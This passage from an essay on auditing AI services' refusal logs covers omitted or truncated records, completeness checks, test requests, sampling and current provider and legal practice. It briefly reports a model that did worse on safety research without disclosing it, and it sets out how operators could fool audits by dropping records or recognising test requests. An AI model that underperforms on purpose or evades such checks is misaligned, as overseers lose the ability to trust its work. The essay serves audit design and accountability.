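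The digest doesn't identify which build of the software the operator tested, so a strict build could pass every attack while users get a lenient one. Sabey plans to add a hash of the deployed software, which an auditor could compare with an attestation from the live service.

The draft also plans for independent challengers, who would run the attacks and sign the results alongside the operator. A challenger could choose the seed at the last moment and keep its own copy of every response. Sending the attacks to the live service from ordinary accounts would be even better, because then the operator could not prepare a special build or write the ledger by itself.

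Challengers could also add attacks that the operator has not seen. Sabey keeps the attacks fixed and public so that readers know what the system refused. But an operator can tune its system to pass a known test, as Luck and colleagues showed with classifiers. A challenger could publish a commitment to some secret attacks before the test and reveal them afterward. Readers would still learn which attacks the system faced, and the operator could not prepare for the secret ones.

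Sabey says the format comes from a working system that runs its attacks on a regular schedule. According to *Succession Receipts* (2026), a companion draft, the project has published sample files, including altered ones that a checker must reject, and maintains a browser-based checker. The independent challengers are still only planned.

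## Omitted decisions

An operator that wants to report a higher refusal rate can leave out records instead of inventing them. In the March example, the system refused 12,000 of 20,000 prohibited requests. Leaving out about 3,600 of the 8,000 it granted would raise the reported rate from 60 to 73 per cent, about as much as inventing 10,000 refusals would. Leaving them out would also be safer for the operator, because every record still in the log would be true. An operator accused of refusing harmless requests could leave out refusals instead.

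### The completeness rule

Kamimura's refusal-events draft includes a rule for catching omissions. Every ATTEMPT that the operator registers with a transparency service must have exactly one outcome, so the totals must satisfy:

ATTEMPTs = DENYs + GENERATEs + ERRORs

The following log breaks the rule in three ways:

| ATTEMPT | Outcomes that refer to it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A-1 | DENY | Correct |
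| A-2 | GENERATE | Correct |
| A-3 | None | No outcome |
| A-4 | DENY and GENERATE | Two outcomes |
| A-5 | ERROR | Correct |
| A-9 (not in the log) | DENY | Outcome without an attempt |

There are five attempts but six outcomes: three denials, two generations and one error. The auditor has to match attempts to outcomes by ID, because the totals can agree even when an outcome is missing. Without the stray denial for A-9, for example, the extra outcome for A-4 would offset the missing one for A-3, and both totals would be five.

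The stray denial may be invented, or the log may have lost the matching attempt. A-4 points to corrupted data, or perhaps to a retry that the operator logged under the old ID. A-3 may be waiting for a human reviewer, so the operator should say in advance how long an outcome can take, and the auditor should treat any overdue outcome as missing. But A-3 would look the same if the operator had recorded the request on arrival, produced an embarrassing picture and then suppressed the record of it. The operator therefore has to record the ATTEMPT before any safety check begins.

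An operator can evade the rule by deleting an attempt together with its outcome. If a correct log has five attempts and five outcomes, removing A-2 and its GENERATE event leaves four of each. A request that the operator never logged is also undetectable. Version 04 of the draft acknowledges both limits. Version 03 claimed that writing the ATTEMPT first "prevents" selective logging, but Kamimura now says only that it makes selective logging detectable among registered attempts.

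Once the operator has registered both events, deleting them from its own files achieves little, because the transparency service still has them. But if the operator registers events daily, it can leave out a pair before either event reaches the service. The service won't detect the omission, since the draft leaves checking the rule to auditors.

Zhao proves that signatures, hash chains and even checkpoints held by outsiders cannot reveal an omitted violation, because leaving it out changes none of them. The auditor needs a record written by someone other than whoever keeps the log.

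### Logs with the end cut off

A hash chain protects old records better than new ones, because no link depends on the records after it. An operator can therefore delete the last 40 of 1,000 records, and the other 960 will still pass every check. The next decision can then become record 961, so the numbering has no gap.

*PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026) describes software that filters what an AI assistant sees while a user shares a screen. The software links its log entries in a hash chain, but Negi and Beshane acknowledge that its check accepts a chain with the end missing, and even an empty one.

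A crash can have the same effect. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a gateway that decides whether AI agents may use software tools and adds each decision to a hash chain in a database. In one test, Shaw set the database to confirm records before they reached the disk, then killed it while requests were arriving. Over five runs, the log lost seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one per run, yet all five chains still verified. Shaw found the losses only because the clients had kept their own list of the decisions they received.

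Several additions make it harder to shorten a log:

| Protection | What it exposes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence numbers | Gaps in the middle | A missing end, or gaps that the operator closed by renumbering |
| Signed count of the records in each batch | Deletions after the operator signed the count | Deletions before that |
| Copy of the log head held outside the operator | Deletions of anything the head covers | Deletions of newer records |

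The time between signed counts or outside copies is therefore very important. In the logs Shaw exported, up to several hundred of the newest records had no signed checkpoint yet. None of these protections covers a decision the operator never recorded.

Missing records do not prove dishonesty. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a log silently lost 9.66 per cent of its records with two simultaneous writers, and 31.32 per cent with eight. Dai and colleagues found real refusals missing from the records of SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents. When a model's reply contained several tool calls, the program refused it and sent back an instruction to make only one. It saved neither the reply nor its own refusal. It refused replies for this or one other reason, without recording them, in 19 of 28 runs with one company's model.

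Careful reading did not reliably identify records with a missing reply. Dai and colleagues asked two AI models whether records from another program were faithful. One model flagged 7 of 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest records. The other flagged 8 of the 14 incomplete records and 11 of 14 honest ones.

### Receipts as a challenge

An auditor can challenge the operator with a signed receipt that a user has kept. With a receipt from Beshane's prototype, the auditor checks the signature, asks for the record with the receipt's sequence number and hash, and verifies that the record belongs to the signed batch covering that number. If the operator cannot produce the record, the receipt shows that a record is missing.

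One receipt can also show that other people's records are missing. If numbering starts at 1 and a user has a receipt for decision 5,000, a log that ends at 4,960 is at least 40 records short. The operator cannot renumber later decisions without contradicting the receipt.

People who received illegal pictures are unlikely to come forward, so an operator that hid granted requests would face few challenges. The operator could also withhold the receipt for any decision it planned to leave out. The user's software can prevent this by rejecting any answer that arrives without a receipt.

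When a system posts its output publicly, anyone can collect that output as evidence. Kamimura's draft has an optional field for the hash of the generated content. If Grok's log had included such hashes, an auditor could have hashed each picture in an outside collection of its posts on X and looked for the matching GENERATE event. The operator would have to hash the file exactly as posted, after any compression. This method cannot find pictures that users generated privately in an app.

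### Test requests

An auditor can also create evidence by sending requests that look like anyone else's and keeping the replies and receipts. After the operator has finalized its log for the period, the auditor reveals the requests and checks whether the log includes them. If the operator learned of them earlier, it could add any missing records.

Suppose the operator drops a share q of all decisions at random. Each test has a probability of 1 − q of appearing in the log, so k independent tests all appear with probability (1 − q)^k. The chance that at least one is missing is therefore:

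1 − (1 − q)^k

If the operator omits 2 per cent of decisions, 150 tests have a 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95 per cent, chance of catching at least one omission. If it omits 0.1 per cent, the same chance requires about 3,000 tests. The number of tests needed does not depend on how many requests the service handles.

The tests also give a rough idea of what share of records is missing. If 3 of the 150 have no record, the best estimate is 2 per cent, but the true share could plausibly be from 0.4 to 5.7 per cent.

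The operator may claim that a missing request never arrived, and a receipt settles that dispute. The receipt also helps the auditor find the record. The auditor can hash the test prompt and search for the result if the log uses plain prompt hashes, as in Kamimura's draft, but needs the record's number if the hashes are salted.

#### When the operator can tell

The formula assumes that the operator treats tests like other requests. If it recognises a share r of them and always logs those, the chance of catching it falls to:

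1 − (1 − q(1 − r))^k

If q is 2 per cent and the auditor runs 150 tests, an operator that recognises nine in ten of them has only a 26 per cent chance of being caught. If it recognises all of them, the chance is zero. An operator could recognise tests by their use of new accounts, the auditor's network address or prompts copied from a public dataset.

#### When the operator drops only certain decisions

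An operator hiding something is unlikely to drop decisions at random. Suppose the service handled three million requests in March, and the operator dropped only the 3,600 granted requests from the earlier example, or 0.12 per cent of the total. A set of 150 tests resembling the general traffic would have about a 16 per cent chance of detecting the omission, and a set of 150 requests for landscapes would have no chance.

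The auditor should instead send the kind of request the operator has a reason to hide. The 3,600 dropped decisions are 18 per cent of the 20,000 prohibited requests, so 20 prohibited tests would catch the operator about 98 per cent of the time. For an image service, the auditor could use photographs of adults who have agreed to take part. The auditor has no such option for sexual images of children, because even asking for them may be a crime. An operator could also drop only the decisions of long-standing users, so some tests should come from older accounts.

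Omissions may cluster in time as well. Two per cent of a 30-day month is about 14 hours. If the operator deleted one block of that length, about three of 150 tests spread evenly over the month would fall within it, but 150 tests sent in one afternoon would probably all miss it.

#### Estimating from several incomplete logs

An auditor with two separate logs can estimate how many decisions are missing from both. Suppose a gateway logged 900 decisions and the model's server logged 800, with 720 in common. The server's log contains 80 per cent of the gateway's decisions, so it probably contains about 80 per cent of all decisions. The total would then be about 1,000. The two logs together list 980, so about 20 are in neither.

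Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested a version of this method on the actions of AI agents. The test system lost records because Theodoro kept shutting down the programs that relayed them. The method's 95 per cent interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 usable runs. Another 23 runs failed integrity checks, and counting those as misses lowers the result to 269 of 300.

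The method is much less promising for refusals. One of Theodoro's sources was the final state of the system, such as changed files and sent messages. A refusal changes nothing, so the final state cannot reveal it. Without that source, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs.

Selective omission can also bias the results. In a simulation where records of certain actions were 1.2 times as likely as others to go missing, the interval contained the true value only about a quarter of the time, and nothing in the result indicated a problem. An operator that leaves out embarrassing decisions creates the same kind of bias deliberately.

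### One gateway and the ways around it

The operator can prevent many omissions by sending every request through one gateway that must save a record before it answers. If it cannot save the record, it returns an error. Shaw's main test used such a gateway, with a database that confirmed a record only once it was on disk. Shaw tested it under 13 kinds of fault, including crashes, a full disk and cut network connections. Clients received 125,112 decisions, and each was in the log exactly once.

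Saving records one at a time limits speed, as it does in Beshane's prototype. On Shaw's laptop, one chain sustained a median of 58.5 decisions a second while answering 99 per cent of requests within half a second. This is well above Grok's average of six images a second, although a real service also has to handle peaks. Giving each of four customers a separate chain roughly tripled total throughput, but an auditor then has to watch four log heads.

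These results should be applied to refusals with care. Shaw did not test requests that the gateway blocked for breaking a policy while a fault was active. The forbidden requests in the test came from agents whose violations the gateway records but allows. The gateway also turned away 29,166 requests because it was overloaded or could not complete and save a decision, and all but one of these left no decision in the log. Users may mistake such errors for refusals, so an auditor who compared their complaints with the log could find thousands of missing decisions even though the operator had hidden nothing. The operator should therefore keep a separate record of outages.

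An auditor should also check what happens when the gateway is unavailable. The software Shaw tested can either block the agent's action or let it go ahead and leave a marker in a client-side file. By default, it lets the action go ahead.

Even a perfect gateway logs only the requests that reach it. Suppose an image service sends requests from its website through a gateway, but an old version of its phone app still connects directly to the model. The gateway's log can be complete, its hash chain intact and its attestation genuine, while app users generate thousands of pictures that it doesn't record. The attestation shows only which program handled the website's requests. An audit of Grok would have had to cover its account on X, its app and its website.

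Kamimura says that trusted hardware alone does not establish that every request was logged. The design in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* requires exactly one complete record for every action an agent proposes, including rejected ones, but it assumes that the infrastructure intercepts every execution, which is what an auditor needs to verify.

A counter at the gateway becomes unreliable for estimating the total number of actions if even a small share of them bypass it. Theodoro simulated a gateway that numbered every action passing through it, then estimated the total from the numbers that survived in incomplete logs. The 95 per cent interval contained the true total 94 per cent of the time when records went missing one by one, but only 0.2 per cent of the time when 5 per cent of actions bypassed the gateway. It never contained the true total when records disappeared in blocks of 12,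 as they might during an outage.

The auditor can send test requests through every public channel, including old versions of the app. Users' software can reject answers that lack a receipt from the gateway. The operator could also encrypt the model's weights so that only the attested gateway can load them. But an operator that trained the model can keep another copy, and evidence from the gateway cannot rule out a private service running on that copy.

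### Declined work that nobody calls a refusal

A log can contain every decision and still record some refusals under another name. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, with classifiers that screened each request before the model received it. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the flagged subjects were cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building advanced AI, and distillation (training one model on another's output). The service could refuse a flagged request or pass it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tell the user it had done so.

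For AI research, however, Anthropic at first covertly limited the model's usefulness. Fortune (2026) reported on 10 June that the company had reversed this policy after a backlash that began within hours of the release. Anthropic told Fortune that flagged requests about developing advanced AI would "visibly fall back to Opus 4.8", and that developers using its programming interface would receive a reason. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional testers could not easily tell which model had answered them.

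Under Kamimura's draft, a request that a weaker model answered would count as a GENERATE event, because the system produced content. The system logs the optional model ID, like the policy ID, before the classifier runs, so the log would list Fable 5 even if Opus 4.8 wrote the answer. The log would satisfy the completeness rule without showing that Fable 5 had declined the request. To prevent this, the outcome should identify the model that answered and any classifier that flagged the request.

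A user's settings can also affect the refusal count. According to Anthropic's help page, automatic model switching is on by default, and if the user turns it off, a blocked request pauses the conversation. The same classifier result can therefore lead to an answer for one user and a refusal for another. Bills may again help an auditor, because Anthropic charges for requests that certain classifiers block before any output, whether or not the service then switches models.

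Partial answers raise a similar problem. Suppose a user asks an image service to put a woman in a bikini, and it returns a picture of her in a raincoat. The service has declined the request, but it has also generated a picture. The draft allows only one outcome per request, so the operator has to choose between DENY and GENERATE, and can pick whichever makes its figures look better. The auditor should ask for a separate label for partial answers.

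The hardest case is a model that accepts a task and deliberately does it badly. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. The operator may not know about such a decision, so even an honest operator would log an ordinary answer. To detect it, an auditor would have to give the model many pairs of equally difficult tasks that differ only in their stated purpose, and compare the quality of its work.

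## Carrying out an audit: access, samples and current practice

A random sample can only represent the log it comes from, so an auditor should look for invented and missing records before relying on any replays. The rest of the audit depends mostly on doing things in the right order:

1. Agree with the operator on the claim, the period, what counts as a mismatch, and how long the operator has to produce evidence.
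2. Get every policy version in force during the period, the schedule of when each one applied, and the signed log heads, preferably from outside witnesses.
3. Draw records at random.
4. Replay them, once each for fixed rules and repeatedly for a language model.
5. Find out what caused each mismatch.
6. Report the results, including the records that nobody could replay.

The second step has to come before the third, because an operator that already knew the sample could omit from the policy history any version that made those refusals look wrong.

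Zhao's method does not cover sampling. No sample can support a claim about every action, because a violation may be among the records the auditor did not draw. A claim tested by sampling must therefore include a rate. For the image service, it might read, "The policy version in force required at least 99 per cent of our refusals in March."

### How many refusals to replay

Suppose the auditor replays n randomly drawn refusals and all of them match. The highest mismatch rate still consistent with that result, at 95 per cent confidence, is:

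p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For a sample of 300 refusals, p is 0.99 per cent. If 1 per cent of the refusals in the log were bad, a sample of 300 would contain none of them 4.9 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The size of the log hardly matters, so 300 replays are about as informative for a service with three million refusals as for one with 12,000.

A few mismatches raise the limit considerably:

| Refusals replayed | No mismatches | 1 mismatch | 3 mismatches |
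|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

An auditor who replays 300 refusals and finds one mismatch cannot confirm the 99 per cent claim, even though 99.7 per cent of the sample matched. The auditor should fix the sample size in advance, because drawing more records until the result looks better would make the confidence level meaningless.

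Missing evidence weakens an audit more than a few mismatches do. For example, 280 of the 300 refusals might match, while the operator can't supply the photographs for the other 20. The upper limit on the mismatch rate is then 1.1 per cent if those 20 are no worse than the rest, but about 9.5 per cent if all 20 would have failed. The auditor should publish both figures.

A sample of the whole month also gives little evidence about a policy version that ran for one day. About ten of the 300 refusals would come from that day, and even if all ten match, that rules out only mismatch rates above 26 per cent. If the claim covers each version separately, each version needs its own sample.

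### Drawing the sample after the log is fixed

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, describe a system that seals records before anyone chooses which to check. They built it for fine-tuning, in which a customer pays a provider to train an existing model further on the customer's data. The provider could skip some of the training and invent the records. Their formula for the chance of catching this applies equally well to refusals:

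P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

N is the number of records, k is the number that would fail a check, s is the sample size, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A sample of ten from 200 records has a 5 per cent chance of including a failing record if there is one, and a 41 per cent chance of including at least one if there are ten. If 120 of the image service's 12,000 refusals in March would fail, a sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

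The formula applies only if the log can't be changed once the auditor has drawn the sample. A sample of 300 would contain about three of the 120 bad records. An operator that could edit the log after seeing the sample would only have to falsify those three to reduce the chance of detection to zero.

In the full design, the provider seals its records first. The auditor then takes the next value from drand, a public service that regularly publishes random numbers, and combines it with the head of the log:

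seed = H(random value, log head)

The seed determines which records the auditor checks. It is a value that the operator can't predict and the auditor can't choose, and anyone can use it to recompute the sample later. An operator could still prepare several versions of its log and present the one that gave the most favorable sample, so an outside witness should receive the log head before the random value appears. The prototype that Xia and colleagues tested on fine-tuning, however, generated its random numbers locally.

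They used it to check 100 training steps of a seven-billion-parameter model, after falsifying the records of three. The eighth record checked, from a random sample of ten, showed no change to the model's weights. Replaying the step produced a change of 0.085, so the software rejected the record. The audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training.

Xia and colleagues also tried checking unusual-looking records more often than ordinary ones. When the provider had used the wrong learning rate at five steps, which made those steps stand out, they needed 12 checks instead of 37 for a 90 per cent chance of selecting a bad step, and the audit took about half as long. When the provider had skipped five updates, the bad steps looked ordinary, and the method needed 46 checks and took 38 per cent longer than random sampling. The researchers chose these sample sizes knowing where the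 faults were, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

An auditor of refusals could usefully supplement the random sample with records that have scores just above the threshold, late receipts or times close to a policy change. The two sets of results have to stay separate, because the mismatch rate among suspicious records is not an estimate of the rate for the whole log.

### Why answered requests belong in the sample

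Replaying granted requests helps to establish which policy version was running. It becomes essential if the operator claims to have applied its policy evenly.

In the March example, the image service refused 12,000 prohibited requests and granted another 8,000. Suppose most of the 8,000 came from paying accounts, for which an undisclosed setting raised the refusal threshold. All 12,000 refusals could still match on replay, and the unfairness would show only in the granted requests, which the cited policy would have refused.

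If the logged scores are accurate, the auditor can find these requests by searching the log for grants that scored above the published threshold. If the operator falsified the scores, the auditor has to recompute them from the original photographs, and a small sample may not include any of these requests. The 8,000 make up 0.27 per cent of nearly three million granted requests. A random sample of 300 grants has a 55 per cent chance of including at least one, and raising that chance to 95 per cent requires a sample of about 1,120.

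The auditor can also compare how often the service refuses similar requests from different groups. Suppose it refused 90 per cent of 200 free users' requests that scored above the threshold, but 60 per cent of 200 such requests from paying users. The gap is 30 percentage points, give or take about eight, which is far too large to be due to chance. The auditor can compare countries, languages, or the app and the website in the same way.

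### Sorting the mismatches

Suppose 12 of the 300 refusals fail to match. They may have quite different causes:

- Seven cite version 8, but only version 7 would have refused them. All seven come from one server in the ten minutes after version 8 took effect. The server was probably still running version 7 while the log gave the new version's number, which is a logging fault.
- Four come from one account, and two of those are requests for landscapes. The operator has probably blocked the account under a rule it didn't disclose.
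- One fits no version and no pattern. When the auditor runs the original build of the software, it refuses the request again, although the policy file calls for a grant. The software made a wrong decision.

The claim that the published policy required the refusal is false, even if the undisclosed rule that led to it is defensible. The operator might have blocked the account because of a court order, for example.

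The operator has an interest in calling every mismatch a logging fault, so the auditor should ask for evidence beyond the operator's explanation, such as the server's deployment records. The audit report should give the total number of mismatches, 12 out of 300, before any breakdown.

Zhao recommends reporting a lost log as a separate finding about record-keeping. For an audit of refusals, the report should also include the random seed, the log heads and the hashes of the policy versions, so that a second auditor can repeat the work. None of these reveals a user's prompt.

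### What operators can hand over today

Kamimura's refusal-events draft describes an "Evidence Pack" for regulators and auditors. A typical pack contains the events, receipts from the transparency service, the results of the completeness check, the public keys, and a list of contents with checksums. An auditor could use it to check signatures and count outcomes, but could not replay the decisions, because the pack has no prompts, policy files or classifier.

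According to the October version of the draft, Kamimura's organisation has published a proof of concept, but nobody has assessed it against the draft's definitions, and no regulator, court or auditor has accepted an Evidence Pack in any proceeding.

Companies that build products on the large AI providers' models already receive some information about each refusal. It seldom identifies the policy version.

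Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that when one of the company's classifiers stops a request, the response gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping, names the model and usually names a policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio". It also includes a short explanation, whose wording may change. The sample response contains no policy version. If a second model then answers the request, the response names both models and the category that caused the switch. A customer who kept these responses would have the information missing from Kamimura's minimum record when a weaker model answers.

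After such a switch, Anthropic's service may send later requests in the same conversation to the second model for about an hour without trying the first. An auditor who replayed one of those requests by itself could get a refusal that the user never saw, so the log has to include the earlier switch.

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists two other kinds of refusal. A request that fails an input or copyright check returns an error, and a refusal that the model writes itself arrives as ordinary text. A customer who counted only responses marked "refusal" would miss both.

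Google returns more detail about its adjustable filters. Google's *Safety and content filters* shows a blocked reply with separate scores for the probability and severity of each type of harm. The filter for dangerous content blocked this reply, which had a probability score of 0.954. The customer sets the threshold, and so can log it. These filters have no version number of their own, but Google says it doesn't change them once it has released a model version, so the model's version number should identify the filter too. An auditor has to rely on Google's statement for that. The filters are off by default on newer models, and Google returns no scores when they are off.

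Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lets customers configure a filter called a guardrail. AWS's *Deploy your guardrail* defines a guardrail version as a snapshot of the filter at a point in time, and its *apply_guardrail* shows that the response includes the version applied, along with the filter's strength setting and confidence. This is close to the record an auditor wants, but it covers only the customer's filter, so it can't be used to explain why the model behind the filter declined a request.

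OpenAI's response format has a field for the model's own explanation of a refusal, and can also show that a reply is incomplete because of a content filter. OpenAI's *Cancel a response* lists error codes such as "bio_policy" and "image_content_policy_violation". These codes identify a subject, but OpenAI's *safety checks* warns that enforcement criteria may change with new models or patterns of use.

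One code can also have two meanings. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer may receive "cyber_policy" because a classifier flagged the request, or because OpenAI has suspended the customer's access over earlier traffic. In the second case, even a harmless request would fail, and an auditor who replayed it through the classifier would find no reason for the refusal.

Customers who think OpenAI has blocked a legitimate request can contact support. In *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, OpenAI asks them for the exact message, the model, the time and the request ID, but not for a policy version. OpenAI may be able to look up the version from the time and the ID, but customers can't check the result.

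### Outside staff with inside access

No interface gives customers the classifier's weights or the provider's full log, so an auditor who needs either has to work inside the company or on its systems.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

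OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

An audit of refusals would have to cover the logs and the policy history. Limits on publication need not do much harm. An operator might reasonably insist on redacting a threshold or a prompt, but an auditor could still publish the number of matches, mismatches and records that nobody could replay. Redacting any of those numbers would defeat the purpose of the audit. Delays matter more, particularly if the operator is meanwhile using the claim to answer a regulator.

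### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires some AI systems to support logging, but the requirement doesn't cover most of the refusals discussed so far. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. High-risk systems fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control. Annex I covers products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. A tool that screens job applicants would be covered, but a general chatbot or image generator normally wouldn't.

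These duties are not yet in force. An amendment adopted in July 2026 postponed them, and Zhao gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. Technical standards may fill in some of the detail. At the end of September, an international standard for AI logging was in final draft and a European one was awaiting approval.

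An investigation can take longer than six months, and Ofcom's case on X was still open after nine. Kamimura suggests keeping refusal events for at least two years where the law requires records, but adds that following this advice doesn't by itself establish compliance.

American state laws concentrate on companies' safety plans and on serious incidents:

| State | In force | Main duties for large developers of frontier AI |
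|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York (RAISE Act) | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

According to the trade publication The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York's revenue threshold is $500 million a year and its maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. The law firm Morrison Foerster says in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that the Illinois law is the first state law to require independent audits of these developers.

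None of these duties requires developers to log individual refusals, but they could still make refusal records important. California forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with their own frameworks. If a framework says that a model refuses requests for help with biological weapons, the developer may need evidence that it does. An auditor in Illinois would have a similar reason to ask for the logs. California's law is mainly about catastrophic risks, which do not include sexualised images, the subject of the Grok case.

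The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to requiring a record of each decision. When an online platform removes a user's post, reduces its visibility or suspends an account, it must generally send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, the law or contract term the platform relied on, and whether it used automated means. All but the smallest platforms must also send these statements, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. A chatbot that refuses a request hasn't restricted anything the user posted, so its refusal probably doesn't require a statement.

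The act also requires the largest platforms, including X, to pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditors access to relevant data and premises. This gives auditors a stronger right of access than any AI provider's voluntary arrangement does, but the audit covers the platform's duties under the act rather than its refusals specifically.

The database shows that companies can produce decision records at scale. *The DSA's Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) analyses 353 million statements that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. That is about 41 a second, roughly seven times the rate at which Grok posted images in early January.

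The eight platforms only partly followed the database's structure, and the researchers found many inconsistencies in the platforms' records. X's records were the most inconsistent. The database also leaves out the posts themselves, so an outsider can't check whether the rule cited in a statement called for the decision.
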